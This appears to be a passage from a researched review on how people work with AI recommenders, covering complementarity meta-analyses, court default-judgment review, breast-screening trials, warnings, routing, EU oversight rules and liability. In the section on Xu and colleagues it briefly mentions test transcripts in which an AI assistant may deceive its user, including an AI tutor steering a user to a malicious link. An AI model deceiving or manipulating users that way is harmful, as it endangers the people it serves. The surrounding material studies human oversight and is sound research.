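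Feedback could also reduce the loss without producing complementarity. In three experiments with data on each decision, participants learned to agree more with an AI that was better than they were, provided they had informative signals. Agreeing more brings the pair closer to the AI's accuracy, but people have to learn which recommendations to reject if the pair is to exceed it. Feedback is scarcer at work than in a laboratory, partly because of the selective-outcome problem.

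### Newer AI

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find papers and extract the results. Across 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Only 54 experiments had also tested the AI alone, and in those the pairs again did worse than the better of the two (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the gap to g = −0.20.

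The loss is larger than in 2024, but the intervals overlap so much that the difference may be due to chance. The researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, which often test models that are outdated by publication. Still, almost none of these papers were in the first meta-analysis, so the similar result is good evidence that the earlier losses were not limited to old classifiers.

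In some newer experiments, the pair did beat the better of the two. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), people who managed stock with help from a language model scored about 10% higher than the person or the model, whichever did better without the other (0.534 against 0.484). All of them also had recommendations from conventional planning software. By contrast, *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) reports that averaging the best human forecaster's predictions about new ventures with the best model's did not improve on the model's predictions.

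In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone were right 55.5% of the time and GPT-4o alone 71%, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. Llama-3.1-8B scored 39% alone, but it raised people's accuracy by an estimated 16 percentage points. People also improved on questions that the model could not answer by itself.

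Riedl and Weidmann then applied the same method to the experiments by Bansal and colleagues, in which people received fixed advice from an AI and could not reply. These pairs did worse than unaided people on every item the AI got wrong. The pairs' advantage on law-school questions might not extend to other questions of the same kind.

The conversations may have gone better because people could question the model, but the two sets of experiments also used different tasks, people and AI. A conversation gives the model several attempts at a question, so the model might have achieved some of the same gain by working longer alone.

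### Two suggested answers

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,886 items to members of the public and to GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model. The items included graduate-level science questions, logic puzzles, questions about long stories, and transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user.

On the 952 items in the main test, the model was right 68.9% of the time and the majority human answer 49.9%. The majority human answer was right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, so even choosing perfectly between the two would have scored about 78%. The best rule for choosing between them by confidence scored 0.4 percentage points higher than the model alone, far too small a difference to distinguish from zero in a study of this size.

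The researchers then tried to help people with the items the model was least confident about. New participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows results for the 122 test items.

| | Unaided | With two suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Items the model got right (46) | 43.5% | 60.9% |
| Items the model got wrong (76) | 19.3% | 24.6% |
| All items | 28.4% | 38.3% |

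The model alone scored 37.7% on these items, about half a percentage point below the pair. Three people answered each item, giving 366 answers. About 56 of these were right where the model was wrong, and 54 were wrong where the model was right.

Participants adopted the model's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% when it was wrong, so they could tell good suggestions from bad, but not well. Xu and colleagues describe the 61% as over-reliance, and participants who rejected a wrong suggestion did a little better than those who adopted it (28.9% right against 22.0%). But overall accuracy on the model's mistakes did not fall when people saw the suggestions. Unaided people already got about four in five of these items wrong, so many who accepted a bad suggestion would probably have made a mistake anyway. In the study by Shi and colleagues, by contrast, accuracy on the model's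 mistakes fell sharply.

Xu and colleagues also had the model split each item into smaller questions, much as Shi and colleagues did. This worked for factual questions that needed several searches, but the final answer was wrong on every deception item in the test. In one transcript, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The model wrote ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

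The participants were not experts in the subjects. They could search the internet and use other AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so the unaided scores may reflect some help from AI.

### Checking court files

When someone sued for a debt doesn't respond, the court can rule for the other side without a hearing, which is called a default judgment. In Los Angeles, court attorneys spend an average of about four minutes checking each request against more than a dozen legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt cases in which the court had granted a default judgment and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the court should have refused.

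They built an assistant with the language model GPT-4.1 that recommends whether each requirement is satisfied. It gives a reason and cites quotations or tables from the case files, which average 55 pages. The software first checks that each quotation appears in the files, and the reviewer can click to see it highlighted on the original page.

After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. The researchers randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each group completed 204 reviews.

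| Requirement | Defects in 204 reviews | Unaided | AI alone | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 32 | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 14 | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 6 | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 0 | 95% | 96% | 98% |
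| Sworn declaration | 0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Request consistent with the original complaint | 18 | 90% | 93% | 91% |

The students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate with the assistant and about a quarter faster. The pair also beat the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, though Worledge and colleagues did not find this advantage statistically significant.

Accuracy can mislead here because defects were rare. Someone who approved everything would have been right in 93.8% of the 1,428 decisions, about the same as the assisted students, but would have found none of the 89 defects. The published rates imply that assisted students found 75 of the defects, compared with 67 for unaided students, and wrongly rejected about 76 sound requirements, compared with about 143.

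Worledge and colleagues report that the assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, and that they gained more by following right recommendations than they lost by following wrong ones. The assistant was wrong about 104 times and the assisted students about 90 times. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, they must also have rejected roughly 40 or more of its right recommendations.

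The students were new to this work, and they had more time per case than court staff do. The study also lasted only one session, so it can't show whether they would have kept opening the citations after months with a reliable assistant.

### How easily people could check the answer

A student could check a payment date by opening the cited page, which is much quicker than searching all 55 pages. The people in the study by Xu and colleagues often had no quick way to check an answer. An explanation of a chemistry answer doesn't help someone who doesn't know enough chemistry to judge it, and checking the answer to a logic puzzle can mean solving the puzzle again.

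Each study has some evidence that ease of checking mattered. The assistant cut errors by 47% to 62% on three of the court requirements, which involved searching many pages for a specific fact that the students often got wrong unaided. It cut errors by only 5% on whether the request was consistent with the complaint, where the relevant passages were easier to find. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped most when they made checking easier, for example by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. When checking was tedious, people tended to use a wrong suggestion as a shortcut.

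But the studies differ in other ways that could explain much of the contrast. The students had training and were right 88% of the time unaided, so they could often have caught the assistant's mistakes from their own reading. The people in the other study were right on only 19% of the items the model got wrong, and easier checking can't help much when people wouldn't recognise the right answer. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence that ease of checking matters, because they changed how easy an answer was to check while keeping the task the same.

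People can also check the wrong thing. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised AI agents. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although they found defects much more often on some than on others. Citations have a similar limit, because a highlighted quotation can confirm that a payment date appears in the file but can't rule out a contradiction on another page.

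### What a more accurate machine changes

As a machine improves, a reviewer has fewer errors to catch and more correct recommendations to reject by mistake. Suppose a reviewer of yes-or-no recommendations catches 60% of the machine's errors and rejects 2% of its correct recommendations. The table shows what happens in 1,000 cases.

| Machine's accuracy | Machine's errors | Errors caught | Right advice rejected | Pair's errors |
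|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 60 | 18 | 58 |
| 95% | 50 | 30 | 19 | 39 |
| 98% | 20 | 12 | 20 | 28 |
| 99% | 10 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

Once the machine is right more than about 97% of the time, this reviewer adds more errors than they remove. An organisation that tracked only the pair's accuracy would miss this, because that accuracy keeps rising as the machine improves.

Review can still be worthwhile if some errors are much worse than others. If accepting a wrong recommendation did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the reviewer would still prevent more harm than they caused at 99% accuracy.

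The table also keeps the reviewer's catch rate at 60%, which may be optimistic because people miss more targets when targets are rare. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that checking very accurate output can therefore cost more than checking less accurate output. The number of cases may also grow. If AI helps companies file three times as many applications while better screening halves the error rate, the number of harmful approvals rises by half.

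Reviewers may also put in less effort when the AI is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes recruiters who read résumés less carefully when they had a better AI, and did worse as a result. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) modeled mathematically when this happens. Workers in the model divide limited effort between projects. If they judge the AI's ability correctly, a better AI raises their total output, because they can spend less effort on each project and complete more. If they overrate the AI, they spend too little effort on each project, and over some range a better AI lowers total output. If they underrate it, output still rises, but more slowly.

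Paying people for accuracy becomes an expensive way to keep them checking as the AI improves. Suppose a worker needs at least 10 cents to make a check worth the effort, and a check catches 80% of errors. If the AI is wrong in 10% of cases, checking raises the chance of a right answer by 8 percentage points, so the bonus for each right answer has to be at least $1.25. If the AI is wrong in 1% of cases, the bonus has to be at least $12.50, and the employer pays it in nearly every case. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that when pay depends only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining any given level of effort grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero.

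A better machine may also give people less practice at catching errors. *The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a formula for the share of cases that people must work on themselves to keep their skill constant:

share = gamma / (phi × pi + gamma)

Here pi is the AI's failure rate, phi is how fast people learn from its failures, and gamma is how fast their skill fades on cases they leave to the AI. If phi and gamma are equal, people must work on 91% of cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and 99% when it fails 1% of the time.

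These high figures follow from the assumption that people learn only from cases the AI gets wrong. If people also learn from checking its right answers, but learn less from those than from its failures, the required share still rises as the AI improves. But a doctor who reads a scan without the AI and later sees the biopsy result can learn from the case whether or not the AI would have been right. The colonoscopy studies also gave mixed evidence on whether using AI causes doctors to lose skill.

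## Working arrangements that reduce joint error

An organisation can reduce joint errors without changing the recommender by changing how people work with it. Researchers have mostly tested ways to stop people accepting wrong recommendations. Many of these also make people reject correct ones, which can do more harm than good when the recommender is usually right.

### Asking people to judge first

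Showing people the machine's answer only after they have examined the case can prevent both over-reliance and errors of omission, because the answer can't influence that first examination. In Kunar's experiment, people who searched before seeing the software's marks missed fewer cancers.

The drawback of having people answer before they see the AI's advice is that they may stick to their first answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI.

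Recording an answer first did not slow the veterinary radiologists down, but they had to read every X-ray anyway. If a recommender saves time by letting people skip most of the work, asking them to judge each case first loses most of that time saving. Asking people to answer first makes most sense when they are about as accurate as the machine and copying its mistakes would have serious consequences. If the machine is much more accurate, people who answer first can stick to more mistakes of their own than they avoid copying from it.

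### Making people stop and think

Changing when and how people see advice can also make them think before they accept it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to replace ingredients in meals to reduce carbohydrates. Some had to choose before they saw the AI's suggestion, some saw it only if they asked, and some had to wait for it. Overall, these people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who immediately saw a suggestion and an explanation.

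People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The designs were also more helpful to people who enjoy effortful thinking, and these people may need them least.

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) reports three experiments on food choices. People chose better when the AI gave a recommendation with an explanation, whether they saw it before or after making their own choice, but they learned nothing from it. When the AI gave only the explanation and left them to reach their own conclusion, they chose better and also learned.

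Rastogi and colleagues tried a more selective delay in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), giving people more time on cases where the machine was unsure. When people also knew the reason for the extra time, they were better at rejecting the machine's mistakes on those cases. Selective delay saves time on the other cases, but it doesn't help with mistakes the machine makes confidently.

### Warning people about errors

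Warning people that an AI can be wrong takes little effort. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments by Vicente and Matute with the fictitious tissue samples described earlier. In the first experiment, some students learned that 20% of the simulated AI's recommendations were wrong, and others learned that 80% were correct. In the other two, some participants read a general message that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

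| | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: told 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| First experiment: told 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| First experiment: told neither | 29% | 19% |
| Second experiment: warned | 17% | 14% |
| Second experiment: not warned | 30% | 28% |
| Third experiment: warned | 32% | 15% |
| Third experiment: not warned | 35% | 24% |
| Third experiment: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

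Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the AI's errors works better than stressing its accuracy, but the difference between the groups given these two messages was not statistically significant. The third experiment repeated the second, and this time the warning made almost no difference while the AI was on. The difference after the AI was removed (15% against 24%) was not significant either. All the differences were in the same direction, so warnings probably help, but the size of the benefit is unclear.

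In the first experiment, students who received no information about the AI's accuracy estimated its error rate most accurately (22%, when the true figure was 17%), yet they followed its mistakes most often. Not knowing that the AI made mistakes therefore doesn't by itself explain the errors.

The warnings did not noticeably increase errors on the samples the AI classified correctly. But most of those samples were easy, so someone who ignored the advice would usually have reached the same answer. On harder cases, ignoring correct advice is more likely to cause an error.

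### When scepticism adds errors

Suppose a machine makes yes-or-no recommendations on 1,000 cases and gets 900 right. After a warning, people accept both right and wrong recommendations 10 percentage points less often.

| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right recommendations accepted | 95% | 85% |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 60% | 50% |
| Errors from rejecting right advice | 45 | 135 |
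| Errors from accepting wrong advice | 60 | 50 |
| Total errors | 105 | 185 |

The warning prevents 10 errors and causes 90. To reduce total errors with this machine, a warning would have to lower acceptance of wrong advice by more than nine times as many percentage points as it lowers acceptance of right advice. A less selective warning could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice did much more harm than rejecting right advice, as it might when police decide whether to arrest someone.

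The same calculation applies to prompts and to having people make a judgement before they see the AI's recommendation. An organisation that measures only over-reliance would count the warning in this example as a success.

### Practising on the machine's mistakes

People can learn to recognise a machine's failures by practising on them. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures during training checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly, though not completely.

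Less specific preparation has given disappointing results. In the trial that Sánchez reviewed, doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's errors. In the earlier experiments by Vicente and Matute, practising the tissue task was not enough to protect people from the AI's mistakes. Practice probably works better if people are also told the right answers, since the reanalysis by Berger and colleagues suggests that feedback helps human-AI pairs.

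Employers can keep staff practising during normal work by inserting cases with known answers, as airports do when they add images of weapons to luggage scans. This also measures how often staff catch mistakes. But someone has to collect suitable cases and replace them when an update changes the machine's weaknesses. If the practice cases contain far more machine errors than real work does, staff may become too sceptical of the machine.

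### Showing advice on only some cases

Another way to prevent over-reliance is to hide advice that is likely to be wrong. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues became more accurate when the AI gave a high-confidence prediction and less accurate when it gave an uncertain one, so hiding the uncertain predictions might have kept most of the benefit and avoided much of the harm.

A blank screen can also mislead if the software shows nothing both when it finds no tumour and when it can't assess the image. A radiologist may be falsely reassured in the second case, so the display has to distinguish the two.

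Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, propose changing the advice instead of hiding it. They assume that people ignore a machine when they feel confident, and trust it less on other cases if it often contradicts their confident answers. Suppose that, on the cases a person is unsure about, the person alone gets 60% right and the machine gets 80% right. If the machine contradicts 30% of the person's confident answers, the paper's model predicts that the person will follow it on only 70% of the unsure cases and get 74% of all the unsure cases right. If it contradicts only 5%, the person will follow it on 95% and get 79% right.

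One system switches between two AI models. It uses one to imitate people's answers in cases where they are likely to feel confident, and the other, built to be as accurate as possible, in the rest. In simulations of how people would respond, based on data on human accuracy and confidence, this raised the combined accuracy of person and AI by up to 9% compared with an ordinary AI. The system also deliberately agrees with people when they are confidently wrong. This does not lower accuracy in the simulations because the model of human behavior assumes that confident people never change their minds, but real people sometimes do.

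### Routing and the MASAI trial

Routing gives each case to either the person or the machine, whichever is more likely to be right. This can prevent both over-reliance and under-reliance, because the person doesn't have to judge the machine's advice. But it requires a way to tell in advance which of them is more likely to be right. In the study by Shi and colleagues, confidence scores were too weak a guide, and routing did no better than using the better of the two for every case.

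Risk scores are a much stronger guide in breast screening. MASAI, a Swedish trial, used them to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). Software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI, as is usual in Sweden.

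The trial also used selective display and a partly human-first order. Radiologists saw the risk score from the start. They saw marks on suspicious places only for scores of 8 to 10, and only after reading the images without them. Lång and colleagues expected the scores to influence radiologists, and hoped to use that influence to prevent false alarms when scores were low and missed cancers when they were high.

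The radiologists used their own judgment as well as the scores. They had instructions to recall women in the highest-risk 1% for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Of the first 490 women in that group, they recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer.

Researchers randomly assigned almost 106,000 women between April 2021 and December 2022. The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026), and counts of later cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

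| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. They are the trial's main measure because they include cancers that screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher. The upper limit is below the 20% increase that the researchers had decided beforehand to accept, so the trial showed that the AI arrangement was not unacceptably worse. It did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers, although Lund University's headline was "Fewer missed cancer cases".

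Radiologists also did 44% fewer readings with AI, which is the clearest benefit. The reported rise in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%, is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of cancers found at screening, out of those plus the interval cancers. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so most of the extra ones would probably not have caused symptoms within two years.

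Finding those cancers early may save lives, but some might be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. The trial found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without. These cancers have not spread into surrounding tissue, and some never do. Sánchez points out that none of the trial's three main analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

The trial didn't test the AI alone, so it can't show complementarity. It also can't show whether the scores, the marks or the second reading of high-risk images helped most. It used one AI system at one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Lång and colleagues also warn that radiologists could over-rely on the software once they think it has proved safe.

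Other screening programmes have reported similar gains. According to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, after AI was introduced in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screenings and false alarms fell. In a German study of 463,094 women, the detection rate was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study randomly assigned women, so other differences may have contributed. In November 2026, England began a larger trial that is due to include nearly 700,000 women over three years (CNA, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026).

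### Letting the machine clear cases alone

Programmes could save more work if radiologists didn't read low-risk mammograms at all. Early results from MASAI give an idea of what this would cost:

| AI risk score | Women | Cancers found | Women screened per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 30,464 | 6 | 5,077 |
| 8 and 9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If radiologists had not read the mammograms scoring 1 to 7, they would have done about two-thirds fewer readings in the AI group and missed up to six of the 244 cancers (2.5%). *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports a similar estimate from a Norwegian study of past screenings, in which letting AI clear low-risk scans could have cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening.

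These estimates don't count cancers that both the software and the radiologists missed. Once people stop reading low-risk scans, the programme also loses its quickest way to discover that the software has started to miss more cancers. Having radiologists read a random sample of those scans would still provide some evidence of such a change.

### Independent double reading

Double reading can prevent errors of omission, because a second reader may see what the first missed. It works best if the second reader doesn't know the first one's answer. In MASAI, as is normal in that region, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, so the two readings were not independent.

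Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026), in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, tested a more independent arrangement on 15,356 German women. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If either radiologist or the AI found something suspicious, three specialists discussed the case with the AI's result available and decided whether to recall the woman. The researchers could then compare different combinations of readers:

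| Readers | Cancers found | Cases discussed | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist (average) | 88 | 887 | 494 |
| AI alone | 102 | 1,223 | 424 |
| Two radiologists | 105 | 1,403 | 689 |
| One radiologist and AI | 111 | 1,848 | 704 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 115 | 2,264 | 838 |

Two radiologists plus the AI found ten more cancers than two radiologists alone, but with 861 more discussions and 149 more recalls. One radiologist plus the AI would have found six more cancers than two radiologists alone, with only 15 more recalls, but the difference in cancers found was not statistically significant.

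The AI was a useful partner partly because its errors overlapped less with a radiologist's than another radiologist's did. Two average radiologists missed the same ten of the 115 cancers, compared with about six if their errors had been independent. A radiologist and the AI missed the same four, compared with about three if independent. The study could not count cancers that all three readers missed, so any such cancers would make the true overlap larger.

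Counting cancers also gives each one equal weight, however serious it is. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI found were a type that usually grows slowly, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, a more aggressive type. A programme that replaced a radiologist with the AI might therefore find more cancers but miss some of the most dangerous ones.

### The European rule on human oversight

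Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, though the warning experiments suggest that awareness alone gives limited protection.

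A stricter rule covers systems that identify people from a distance, for example by face recognition. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But where EU or national lawmakers consider this disproportionate, they can exempt police and border authorities.

These requirements were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*) and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products (Leaseurope, *New application dates high risk AI system rules*).

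In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that requiring human oversight can do harm. He examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't provide the oversight these policies call for. The policies then give false assurance, which lets governments adopt faulty algorithms and agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm. Green would require agencies to show that an algorithm is appropriate and that the proposed oversight works, and then to get public approval before using it.

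Human oversight sometimes works. Child-welfare hotline workers in Allegheny County noticed many scores that were too low, although they were worse at noticing ones that were too high. Lawmakers can also improve the conditions for oversight. In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, Johann Laux (2023) accepts that overseers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and proposes rules that assume they are fallible. According to In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, removing people would often be ethically unacceptable and would rule out doing better than the machine alone.

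Green's main point is that a person's presence is not enough, and none of these replies shows otherwise. An agency could answer much of the objection by testing its staff, both before and after it starts using the system, on cases where the machine is known to be wrong.

### Who gets the blame

Liability can also push people towards accepting a machine's advice. In November 2026, Bettelheim's *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* reported on research into how jurors might judge radiologists who overrule AI. In the main study, from 2025, more than 1,300 members of the public considered hypothetical lawsuits against radiologists who had missed a brain bleed or a lung abnormality (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025).

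When the AI had flagged the problem, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain case and 78.7% in the lung case. Fewer did so when the AI had missed it too. Telling participants the AI's error rate also made them less likely to side with the plaintiff.

In the study, the AI was right whenever it disagreed with the radiologist. The results therefore don't show that jurors would punish doctors for rejecting bad advice, and patients would have little reason to sue those doctors. But doctors don't know in advance when they will turn out to be wrong, so the safest legal choice may be to order more tests whenever the AI flags something. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, is concerned about this defensive medicine.

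Having people judge a case before they see the AI's recommendation may give them some legal protection. In a later study, almost 300 mock jurors considered a case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged (Radiology Business, *Medical malpractice and AI*). Jurors sided with the plaintiff less often if the radiologist had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) puts the difference at almost 50%. The patient's outcome was the same either way, so jurors seem to have given the radiologist credit for the extra effort.

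Bettelheim also reports that the American Medical Association called in November 2026 for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Such laws could make doctors less afraid to override AI, but if they also protected doctors who accepted wrong advice without checking it, they would weaken one reason to check.
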